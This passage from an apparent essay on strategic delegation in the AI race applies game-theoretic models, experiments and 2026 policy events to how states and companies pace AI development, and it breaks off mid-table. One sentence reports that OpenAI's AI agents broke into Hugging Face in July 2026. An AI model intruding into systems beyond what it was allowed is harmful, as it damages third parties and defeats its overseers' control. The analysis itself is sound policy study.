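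If both governments subsidise, both countries lose, as both owners did when each hired an aggressive manager. Spencer and Brander found the same for research subsidies between two similar countries. Together, the countries would do best if both taxed research. Spencer and Brander expected a government to subsidise its firm if no other government did, but to be willing to negotiate limits if others retaliated.

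### How AI policy can work as a subsidy

A government can make it less expensive for a company to develop AI quickly without paying it for each product. Cheap electricity, access to computing power and large government contracts reduce the cost of training new models, and lighter regulation and protection from lawsuits reduce the cost of taking risks.

Taxpayers fund a subsidy whether or not it works, while protection from lawsuits leaves the losses from an accident with the people harmed, many of whom may live in other countries. Cheap computing power also lets a company run more safety tests, whereas protection from lawsuits only gives it less reason to run them.

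Even without such help, a company is likely to be bolder than its state, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose, as in the contest model, that a catastrophe would be four times as bad for the state as winning would be good. A company that would get half of what winning is worth to the country, but bear only an eighth of the harm, would act as if that ratio were 1 instead of 4, and would race exactly as fast as the bold delegate in that model. The calculation resembles the one behind Jackson and Morelli's political bias.

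A state that left its champion alone would therefore often get a bolder delegate than it wanted. When the two states were equally fearful, each did best with a decision-maker who shared its own estimate of the cost of a catastrophe, which was 4. To get the company to decide that way, the state would have to make it liable for much more of the harm, which would work as a tax on speed.

American law leaves the size of this tax unclear. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* in September 2026 that President Trump still opposed federal legislation on AI and that Congress was at an impasse. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm done by chatbots. OpenAI faced a class action over a July 2026 attack in which its AI agents broke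 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that cannot tell how much it would have to pay may act as if it would pay nothing, or it may become more careful than a clear rule would make it.

### What a company adds

Spencer and Brander assume that the government is dependable and slow to change, and that the firm adjusts to it. In American AI policy the roles look closer to the reverse, since the companies kept hiring and building data centres while the White House changed its policy.

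A company brings its own capital, staff and customers, and it can keep working without an order from the state. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, in offerings that could break records. Once outside investors have paid for years of expected growth, managers who paused development would have to explain the loss to them. Investors can also make a company more careful, since a serious accident would cost them money. Axios said the two companies were trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous.

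A president who changes course can dismiss an AI chief in a day, ending the chief's influence. But closing a company would leave its staff free to use what they know elsewhere. Former OpenAI employees, for example, founded Anthropic in 2021. A rival judging whether the United States would stop developing AI must therefore consider several laboratories as well as the president.

This momentum would help a state whose rival backs down. If the rival would race in reply instead, the state would want to be able to stop its champion, and the momentum would make that harder.

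### Aims of its own

A government also cannot expect as much loyalty from a company as from an official. In the table, the home firm gains from a subsidy in every case, including the price example, where its country loses $150. The tax that would help its country cuts the firm's profit almost in half. When both governments subsidise, each country is $112 worse off than with no subsidies, but each firm is $176 better off. Both firms therefore have reason to lobby for a subsidy race that harms both countries.

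Spencer and Brander noted that a firm would naturally prefer to have the subsidy, which moves money from taxpayers to its shareholders. They also accepted a referee's point that their model would not apply where "the government follows the directions of a corporation." In that case, the subsidy serves the company's aims rather than a government strategy to influence a rival. Foreign observers may find it hard to tell the two cases apart, since either government would give its company money and few rules.

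A company may also give too little attention to dangers that mainly affect other people. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. A chip maker's interests can also conflict with the state's, because the company profits by selling to the rival.

Competition between domestic companies can do the most damage. In the contest model, suppose that both states count a catastrophe as a loss of 4, and that the home state leaves the race to two companies. Each company acts as if the loss were 1 and treats the other's victory as its own defeat. Together they race so fast that the foreign state gives up, because going any faster would add more to its expected loss from catastrophe than to its expected gain from winning. The home country is then certain to win if there is no catastrophe, but the chance of catastrophe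 is 25 per cent and the home state's payoff is −0.25. Its payoff would be 0.041 with only one such company, and 0.05 if it chose the speed itself.

In this example, the foreign state withdraws, as strategic delegation intends, but the home state is still worse off because the two companies are now racing each other and the withdrawal does not slow them. If the foreign state put the cost at 9, it would also withdraw, but the home state would get −0.25 instead of the 0.356 it could have had without either company.

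### Companies that asked to slow down

American AI companies had begun to worry about racing one another by the autumn of 2026. In September, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the leading companies coordinate with help from the United States and other democratic governments, and that those governments also try to work with authoritarian ones. He wanted outside evaluators to have employee-like access to the companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI both promised. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported "pacing" development but not stopping it, and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown.

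President Trump rejected an AI slowdown two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry for one (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible.

The public evidence suggests that the principal was less cautious than several of its champions, which is the opposite of what strategic delegation requires. Garekar reports that Trump and his allies considered the executives' fears overblown or self-serving. A company might indeed want a slowdown that held back its competitors, and none of the three executives had promised to stop alone. But a company that is willing to slow down only if others do is like a state in the trust game, not a delegate that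 will race whatever happens.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a White House agreement. Duball reports that the companies agreed to strengthen internal controls, accept independent audits and have a board-level committee review progress. The White House announced no way to enforce these commitments, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The agreement left the companies to decide how fast to proceed. Amodei said after the meeting that everyone had to work together to win the race and "win safely."

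### How Washington holds its companies back

Government agencies were less trusting. Duball noted that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was missing from Trump's list of agencies that would deal with people who misused AI. About two weeks later, the FTC ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company was presenting its IPO to investors.

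In Brander and Spencer's terms, the FTC's investigation works as a tax on speed because it makes a safety incident more expensive for the company. The timing also shows that outside capital gives the government leverage over a champion as well as making the champion independent, because a regulator can frighten investors even without the power to order a slowdown.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, went further. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might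 steal the results.

OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on December 5. Their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but the companies said there was no immediate threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, quote the companies as saying they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when." The companies will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Clayton, who leads the AI task force, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security and to "America's commercial leadership."

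VandeHei also reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. These reports and the export-control letter that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models suggest that the American government can stop a product. It is less clear that it can stop the underlying research, given the uncertain response to the NSA's request.

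VandeHei found no clear reason for keeping the reviews secret. One possible reason, based on the theory of delegation, is that a government should hide restraints on its companies if it wants a rival to think they are unrestrained. A simpler explanation is that the agency wants to protect its methods and avoid alarming the public. Secrecy would be of limited use against a rival that reasoned as Katz does and so assumed the restraints anyway.

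### Chinese companies and the state

China's government has more formal power over its companies. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A state-backed investor owns a small share of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and has a seat on its board. In November 2020, regulators halted the IPO of Ant Group, a financial company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start.

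The Chinese government has also named champions. In 2017 the science ministry gave several companies responsibility for particular fields of AI, such as autonomous driving for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, was not one of them. The state adopted it as a champion after it had succeeded on a course it chose itself, when President Xi Jinping invited its founder to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025.

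Beijing sometimes puts other goals ahead of speed. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The companies wanted chips that would help them now, but the government wanted them to rely on Chinese suppliers in future. National champions that have to accept slower chips to help another industry are hardly free to race as fast as they can.

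These powers do not show who decides how quickly Chinese laboratories train new models or how carefully they test them. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that the Communist Party would make its laboratories ignore a treaty assumes that it can direct their work closely. The Party can punish a company and control what it sells, but it may still leave the pace of research, much as Washington does, to engineers and managers who have commercial reasons to hurry.

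### Are these companies delegates?

Schelling's board of directors chose its agent and gave the agent a limit that the board could not change in time. Neither government did this with its leading AI companies. Most of them began as private businesses, and the states decided afterwards how much to help or restrain them. A company can still function as a delegate if a rival believes that the state has left the decision to it, but the state would not have planned this advantage.

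Brander and Spencer's model describes this relationship better than Schelling's does, because the state changes what speed costs a company, and the company then pursues its own profit. Their model also requires the state to set its policy first and keep to it. The American government did not do this in 2026, when it told companies to police themselves, investigated two of them and secretly held back their models, all within a few months.

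Meta comes closest to a bold champion among the American companies, because Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, but nothing suggests that Washington favoured Meta in order to influence China. Military contractors could be closer still, since the defence department chooses them and Hegseth has ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. But the department can cancel a contract, and by 2026 the government was reviewing the models themselves.

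The request to pause cryptography research tests whether a state can commit itself by delegating to national champions. If every company complied, the state could still restrain its champions when its leaders became frightened, so a rival had little reason to treat the delegation as a commitment. If some companies did not comply, the state had lost part of its control without choosing to.

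## Laboratory and historical tests

A government cannot see what its rival would have done if someone else had been in charge. Researchers can test this in a laboratory by running the same contest with and without a bold delegate, or estimate it from the records of many past leaders. There are several experiments on delegation and, since July 2026, one on an AI race, but none seems to combine the two.

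### Owners who avoided aggressive managers

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested the Fershtman–Judd model in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, using 72 students in Berlin, mostly of business or economics. Each student played either an owner or a manager throughout. In each of 15 "years", the two owners in a market chose their managers' contracts, everyone saw both, and the managers then decided how much to produce. One contract paid a share of profit, and the other added a sales bonus that should have the same effect as the weight of 0.4 in the earlier quantity example.

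If only one manager has the bonus, theory predicts that this manager will make 28 units and the other 16, so both owners should choose the bonus. The table shows how often owners chose it and how much managers produced when only one had it.

| Version of the experiment | Owners' choices that included the bonus | Output of manager with bonus | Output of manager without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 100% | 28 | 16 |
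| Same opponent throughout, four decisions a year | 18% | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| New opponent each year, four decisions a year | 16% | 23.9 | 21.5 |
| New opponent each year, one decision a year | 27% | 26.3 | 20.6 |

In the first two versions, managers without a bonus made about 18.6 units each when they faced each other and more when they faced a manager with a bonus. They cut back against a manager with a bonus only in the third version, from 21.1 units to 20.6.

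Choosing the bonus therefore reduced an owner's earnings. In the first version, an owner who chose it earned 293 points on average when the other owner did not. When both owners avoided it, each earned roughly 420, judging by their managers' average output. In the second version, nobody chose the bonus in the last five years.

If the manager with the bonus made 24 units, the other could resist by also making 24 instead of 16, which reduced their own firm's profit by only a tenth but cut the first firm's by 40 per cent. Huck and colleagues think the managers disliked ending up with less than their opponents. They suggest that the theory might predict behaviour better if the firms had unequal costs, since some inequality would then be unavoidable.

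A government that refused to back down in an AI race would lose much more than the students did if its own speed added to the danger, so it might resist less. But unlike the students, it would also have to answer to its public for giving way.

### Experiments with a wider choice of contracts

Later experiments gave owners more options. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008) let owners base a manager's pay on sales or on the firm's performance relative to its rival's. Most preferred relative performance, which resembles appointing a nationalist. However, contrary to the theory, managers' output did not respond to the type of contract or its terms. The data also suggest that owners chose relative-performance contracts because they pointed to an outcome better for both firms, not as a strategic commitment.

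Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, had 180 people play principals and agents. Each principal chose how much weight, between 0 and 2, their agent gave to that principal's profit. The agent's weight on the other principal's profit was 1 minus that number. As in Miller and Pazgal's model, an agent with a weight above 1 wanted to hurt the rival, and one with a weight below 1 cared about the rival a little. Everyone saw the weights before the agents acted.

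When the agents' actions were strategic substitutes, theory predicted that principals would choose a weight of 1.4, and they chose 1.38 on average. When the actions were strategic complements, theory predicted a weight of 0.6, but principals chose 1.19. About 60 per cent of their choices made the agent more aggressive than the principal, although theory predicted that a less aggressive agent would earn them more. Potters and Yang think this is because the agents cooperated more than theory predicted without encouragement.

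These results support delegation better than those of Huck and colleagues, but here too rivals gave way less than theory predicts. With substitutes, raising one principal's weight by 1 reduced the rival agent's action by about 0.11 on average, whereas the formula Potters and Yang derive implies a reduction of about 0.36 near the predicted weights. They calculate that, given how agents actually behaved, principals should have settled on a weight of about 1.16. Principals were therefore more aggressive than their rivals' responses justified, and they earned 64.5 points on average, less than the 73.5 that theory predicts without delegation.

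Potters and Yang also summarise evidence from real companies. Kedia (2006) found that executives' pay depends less on profit and more on sales in industries where firms' actions are substitutes. Bloomfield (2018) found that pay based on revenue is more common in concentrated industries where firms compete on quantity, but only after a new rule made companies disclose executives' pay. This fits the argument that a rival must be able to see the mandate. Potters and Yang warn that it is hard to determine from such studies whether competition shapes pay or the reverse.

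### Bargaining through a delegate

In the ultimatum game, as in Koçkesen and Ok's example, both sides get nothing if the responder refuses the proposer's offer. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found in *Strategic Delegation* that proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether delegation was required or optional.

The delegate helped without committing the proposer to anything. Huck and colleagues explain the result by noting that a responder who refuses an unfair offer also hurts the delegate, who may not deserve it. A state might similarly escape some blame for racing if its rival blames the official in charge, although the rival would face the same danger.

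Delegation could also hurt responders. They received less when they used a delegate whose contract the proposer could not see, because proposers thought such a delegate would accept a low offer. Koçkesen and Ok would have expected a rational proposer to conclude the opposite. A government that appoints an AI chief with secret orders therefore cannot count on its rival to assume that the orders are bold.

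*Lying about Delegation* describes a version in which the proposer can make the offer but blame it on a third party, and the responder cannot check who made it. A head of government could similarly control an AI programme in private while blaming its speed on an accelerationist minister.

### Hawks and the conflicts they start

Experiments can show how people respond to a bold opponent when small sums of money are at stake, while historical records show what leaders did when lives were. A historical test first requires evidence that bold leaders behave differently. Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders' Willingness to Use Force*, estimated the hawkishness of all 2,965 national leaders from 1875 to 2004.

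Hawkishness cannot be observed directly, so Carter and Smith inferred it from biographies. Their simplest measure uses 11 facts, such as whether a leader had fought in a war, had a military career, had been a rebel or had come to power irregularly. A second measure adds political orientation and psychological traits. Both start by assuming that Hitler was a hawk and the Dalai Lama a dove.

Carter and Smith then tested whether the scores predicted conflict. On the second version of the scores, a leader one standard deviation more hawkish than another had about 50 per cent higher odds of starting an international crisis and about 30 per cent higher odds of starting a militarised dispute. Two broader versions are less independent of the outcome, because Carter and Smith used past disputes to decide whether traits such as being a lawyer or an aristocrat should count as hawkish.

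The difference is small in absolute terms. According to *Leaders and War*, a later analysis of the same scores, the chance that a leader starts at least one conflict in a year rises from about 3 per cent for the strongest dove to 6 per cent for the strongest hawk. That comparison accounts for the number of a country's neighbours, whether it is a major power and how long it has been at peace.

The scores can also mislead in individual cases. Jimmy Carter scores as a hawk, and Franklin Roosevelt, who led the United States through most of the Second World War, scores as slightly more dovish than Neville Chamberlain, who tried to appease Hitler. A foreign government that judged an AI chief by biography alone could make similar mistakes.

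The link between hawkish leaders and conflict also depends on how secure the leaders are in office. In *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation*, Jeff Carter reports that, between 1919 and 2001, hawks were more likely than doves to start crises, especially when they were unlikely to lose power. If AI officials behave like heads of government, an accelerationist with a firm mandate would differ more from a cautious official than an accelerationist who feared dismissal would.

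These findings don't show that hawks get what they want. Hawks start more conflicts, which might mean that rivals resist them, and Jeff Carter found that countries tend to replace their leaders with more hawkish ones when a crisis is already likely. Malis warns that the same may be true of defence ministers. *Leaders and War* reports that Carter and Smith advise against using their scores to predict how conflicts end, because a country may choose a hawkish leader after a war has begun.

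### Reputations for madness

Richard Nixon believed that foreign adversaries would give in to a leader they thought unstable, an idea now called the madman theory. Roseanne McManus's *Crazy like a Fox?* was the first large statistical test of the theory, and it used news reports to measure how mad foreign observers thought each leader was.

The theory did badly. McManus found that a reputation for madness only harmed general deterrence, the ability to discourage challenges before a crisis begins. In a crisis, a strong reputation for madness was generally harmful or at least unhelpful. A slight one could help if the leader's country was not too powerful compared with its opponent, according to the corrected conclusions of *Crazy like a Fox?*

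A mad leader's threats are easier to believe, but McManus's *Crazy Like a Fox?* attributes the harm to the leader's promises to keep the peace, which are harder to believe and so give an opponent less reason to concede. The same problem arises in the trust game when a delegate is certain to race.

The finding that a slight reputation helps weaker countries fits the bargaining model, in which a weaker country can gain from a biased leader. It gives less support to the idea that a front-runner can keep its lead by appointing an accelerationist.

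An LSE (2017) analysis found a similar result for disputes. Leaders whom others considered "really mad" were less likely than sane or slightly mad ones to change the status quo in their favour or make the other side yield, although they might get away with some provocations. According to the analysis, it is also hard to separate being mad from seeming mad. A leader who really is mad may lose disputes through bad decisions, even if the reputation is useful.

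These comparisons also face a selection problem, because reckless and cautious leaders start different disputes. Suppose that each country has ten possible disputes, four easy and six hard. A cautious leader starts only the four easy ones and wins three, a success rate of 75 per cent. A reckless leader starts all ten and wins the same three easy ones plus two hard ones, a success rate of 50 per cent. The reckless leader has a lower success rate, although the reckless leader's country won more disputes in total and opponents conceded no less in any given dispute.

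The bias can also run the other way, because a concession may never appear in the data if the rival gives way before any dispute starts. McManus's test of general deterrence partly addresses this by measuring whether challenges happen at all. But a leader may earn a reputation for madness during years of hostility that would have brought challenges anyway.

*Four Types of Madness* (2019) argues that "madness" covers many dispositions, some of which may help in coercive bargaining, so the madman theory may hold for some kinds of madness and not others. An accelerationist may not seem mad. An official who calmly and consistently believes that AI is safe would be more predictable than an erratic one, so a rival could more easily believe the official's promises on matters other than speed. The rival would probably still doubt a promise to slow down.

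### An experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked people to play companies racing for technological supremacy. They recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338. The average age was 28.5, and 44 per cent were South African.

The researchers matched participants in pairs. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

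The winner, but not the loser, might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

The table shows how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round. The last two columns are calculated from the rules for an average race of nine rounds.

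| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Expected points each if both always choose Safe | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no difference, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that it would. Part of the reason may be that a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to beat an opponent who always chose Safe, with an expected payoff of about 99 points even at the highest risk.

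Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles on a coin toss, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice measured their willingness to take risks but did not significantly predict who would choose Unsafe. The opponent's behaviour was a much better predictor. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

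Being behind also mattered, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant without participants' first choices. After a round in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

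Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance. In their planned statistical model, the effects of the opponent's last choice and of race position both narrowly missed significance. They also warn that a player's last move depends on everything before it, so the results do not establish that one player's choice caused the next.

They then compared four strategies in a model where successful strategies spread by imitation. Always choosing Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, it is better to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move, and at 90 per cent to start with Safe and then copy. The last strategy resembles that of the official who suited the front-runner in the Subversion world and would race only if the laggard did.

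### Choosing a delegate by attitude to risk

If willingness to gamble has so little effect on how people race, a state that appoints a gambler may not get a bolder decision-maker. Even at the top of the experiment's 95 per cent confidence range, going from the safest gamble to the riskiest would raise the odds of an Unsafe choice by only about a fifth. The opponent's last move had a much larger effect. Fernández Domingos and Han note that measured risk preferences are also weak predictors of behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments.

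A single choice between gambles for less than £2 is a crude measure of character, however, and a delegate may be bold because they think catastrophe is unlikely, not because they like to gamble. The experiment could not test the effect of such beliefs directly because it told everyone the true risk. In the closest available comparison, participants facing a maximum risk of 10 per cent chose Unsafe only eight percentage points more often than those facing 60 per cent.

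If beliefs have similarly small effects, an official who thinks AI is fairly safe might act much like one who fears it, at least once a race has begun. But the groups differed in more than their level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent risk group later, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent risk group. Once the analysis controlled for such differences, the level of risk had no significant effect.

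Hawkish leaders start more conflicts in Carter and Smith's data, which suggests that character matters more than the laboratory result implies. The two results may be compatible. A leader's biography reflects experience, beliefs about force and political allies as well as a taste for risk. Leaders who start a crisis also choose when to act, whereas the laboratory participants were already in a race.

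A state choosing a delegate would therefore learn more from how a person has responded to rivals than from a general reputation for boldness. The appointment might also change little, because even a cautious official may well race if their country is falling behind or a rival has just cut its safety testing. If the rival understood this, appointing an accelerationist instead would make as little difference as it did in the pre-emption game.

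### From players to states

In the AI experiment, a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so a rival's unsafe choice gave participants no reason to slow down out of fear. The argument for appointing a less cautious delegate depends on that fear, so the experiment could not have supported that argument. The experiment also did not include delegation, which the duopoly experiments tested without any risk of catastrophe.

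Governments may follow the theory more closely than students do, because they have advisers who can work out the best reply and more time than the two minutes Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for each choice. But they have less chance to learn. Owners in the Berlin experiment chose contracts 15 times and could drop the bonus once they saw it failed, whereas a government might appoint only one AI chief during the years that matter most.

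The size of laboratory effects is a poor guide to what a state would do. The tendency to answer aggression with aggression is more likely to carry over, since it appeared among students in Berlin and online players in several countries, and McManus found something similar among national leaders. Even so, a leader facing an uncertain technology might respond differently to the same provocation than one facing a small army.

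A direct test would combine the two kinds of experiment. Each player in a race would choose a delegate from a list showing how each candidate had played before, and a catastrophe would cost both sides their earnings. Only some groups would see the other side's choice of delegate. If delegation works as its supporters expect, rivals should slow down when they can see that the other side has chosen a reckless delegate, and slow down more when the shared loss is larger.

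## Cautious delegates as a commitment to restraint

A state might also appoint a delegate who fears an AI catastrophe more than the state does. In the worked contest, the fearful underdog gained from such an appointment because its rival slowed down. Economists have long discussed a similar choice in monetary policy.

### The conservative central banker

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued that a society can do better with a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the society does. Workers and firms fix wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. Once wages are fixed, a government can create jobs by letting prices rise faster than expected, because this makes labour cheaper. Workers know this and ask for higher wages from the start. The country ends up with more inflation and, on average, no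 extra jobs.

Suppose output rises by one point for each point by which inflation exceeds expectations. The government wants zero inflation and output 2 points above normal. It gives the two aims equal weight, and its losses grow with the square of each miss. Inflation then averages 2 per cent, while output is normal on average. A central banker who gives output only 0.3 times as much weight as inflation is less tempted to create surprise inflation, so people expect less of it. Average inflation falls to 0.6 per cent and average output stays the same.

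The drawback is that a conservative banker does less to soften a slump. If a shock would lower output by 2 points, the government would let inflation rise enough to halve the fall, while the conservative banker would let output fall by about 1.5 points. Rogoff therefore concluded that society should want a banker who is more averse to inflation than itself but doesn't care only about inflation. If shocks of about 2 points are typical in this example, a weight of 0.3 is close to the best choice.

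A very cautious AI official would similarly respond too little to good news, such as a safety breakthrough that made faster development acceptable. But a rival state might use the delay to get ahead, whereas the workers in Rogoff's model are not competing with the central banker. Whether a cautious AI official helps therefore depends on whether the rival slows down too.

### When one firm commits to going slower

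*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may be better off.

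Their model has firms rather than states and does not include delegates, but a firm can make such a commitment by appointing a cautious manager. In a hypothetical example, two firms put shares x₁ and x₂ of their resources into speed and the rest into safety. Firm 1 wins with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂), and the winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability equal to the winner's share in speed. Each firm gets 1 from a safe win, 0 from a safe loss and −1 from a catastrophe, whichever firm causes it.

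Each owner can choose a manager who acts as if a catastrophe would cost 4.

| Costs the decision-makers act on (firm 1, firm 2) | Resources spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Firm 1's payoff | Firm 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 20%, 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4, 1 | 12%, 17% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 4, 4 | 9%, 9% | 9% | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Firm 2 slows because it has become the likely winner. It needs less speed to stay ahead, and a catastrophe would now more often deprive it of a victory. Firm 1 gains only because firm 2 slows. If firm 2 had kept spending 20 per cent on speed, firm 1's payoff would have fallen to 0.16.

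An owner whose rival has hired a cautious manager gets 0.36 by hiring one too and 0.33 otherwise. Each owner therefore prefers a cautious manager whatever the other does, and both end up better off. In the quantity example, by contrast, both owners hired aggressive managers and lost money.

The result depends on the assumption that only the winner's recklessness is dangerous. In the earlier contest, where speed by either side added danger, two equally matched sides gained nothing by appointing a cautious delegate.

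### More competitors and a public project

In the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the same resources among more firms increases total speed and the risk of doom. Above a critical number of competitors, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

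More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the same critical number of firms, they can also reduce the risk, because each firm can do more safety work. Above that number, they increase the risk. A government that restricted chips to slow a rival might therefore make a race between two powers more dangerous.

Another option is a public AI project with a mandate to put safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project can improve welfare in some circumstances, and UChicago Harris says it could encourage private competitors to be more careful. The project would itself be a cautious delegate, with its own staff and computers.

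A public project would also be another competitor. In the invented example, adding a third ordinary firm raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 25 per cent. Adding a public project that puts only 5 per cent of its resources into speed lowers the chance slightly, to about 19 per cent. The project wins about 11 per cent of the time, usually safely, but each firm raises the share of its own resources that it puts into speed from 20 to 21 per cent. If the project replaced one of the two firms, the remaining firm would cut that share to 12 per cent. A government would probably get more caution by converting an existing competitor than by adding a slow one.

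### When restraint is stable

In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, whose two firms can speed up or pause at any time, a cautious delegate could matter because the same situation can support both racing and restraint. They derive two cutoffs for the rate at which disaster strikes once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Here α is the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profit, β is the rate at which it lowers its rival's, and g is the speed of safety research relative to a firm at full speed. Suppose a year of progress at full speed raises a firm's profit by about a fifth (α = 0.2) and lowers its rival's by about a tenth (β = 0.1), and safety research advances half as fast (g = 0.5). If the danger is the same no matter how far capabilities are ahead of safety, the cutoffs are 5 and 10 per cent a year.

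Below 5 per cent, a firm does better by racing than by keeping level with safety (pacing), whatever its rival does. Above 10 per cent, a firm would rather pace for a while even if its rival never slowed, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The gap between the cutoffs depends on β, because a firm that slows alone suffers more when its rival's progress harms it more.

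Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same information about the danger, so introducing delegates with different beliefs extends their model. Suppose the true rate is 7 per cent. A delegate who puts it at 4 per cent would race even against a restrained rival, which would end the restraint. A delegate who puts it at 12 per cent would sometimes slow down even against a rival that always raced. Appointing one delegate of this second kind rules out an equilibrium in which both sides always race, but it does not guarantee restraint.

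Patience can have a similar effect. If the danger grows as capabilities move further ahead of safety, the worst dangers come later in the race, so a decision-maker who gives more weight to the future is more willing to pace.

### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh also calculate how much secrecy is compatible with restraint, assuming a fixed delay between developing a model and releasing it. If safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm's progress, a firm that raced secretly during a one-year delay would gain a lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress, and would keep that lead even if its rival then raced too.

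Suppose also that firms in the example discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. If the danger is below 5 per cent a year, they cannot sustain restraint, however short the delay is. At 6 per cent they can sustain it if the delay is no longer than about ten months, and at 8 per cent if it is no longer than about three and a half years. At 10 per cent or more, they can sustain it with any delay.

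Cautious delegates could therefore make restraint less vulnerable to secrecy. Two governments that both put the danger at 6 per cent could not rely on restraint if models stayed hidden for a year, but they could if each appointed an official who put it at 8 per cent. Racing by both sides is also an equilibrium however long models stay hidden, so the officials would still need some reason to expect restraint from each other.

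The other remedy is to shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm can gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, for example through outside evaluators working inside the company. A delegate who admitted such evaluators would give the rival evidence beyond the delegate's reputation for caution.

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop. If monitoring is slow, so that each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, both may keep racing indefinitely even though each would prefer that everyone stopped, because neither wants to stop first. An official known to be willing to stop first might break this deadlock, but would leave the rival slightly ahead.

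### An official who pauses only if the rival does

In the pre-emption game, both sides race and get a payoff of 2, although a mutual pause would give them 3. Only a more cautious official could change this outcome.

Suppose the state appoints an official who thinks any race, whoever takes part, is 1.5 points worse than the state does.

| Outcome | State's payoff | Official's valuation |
|---|---|---|
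| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
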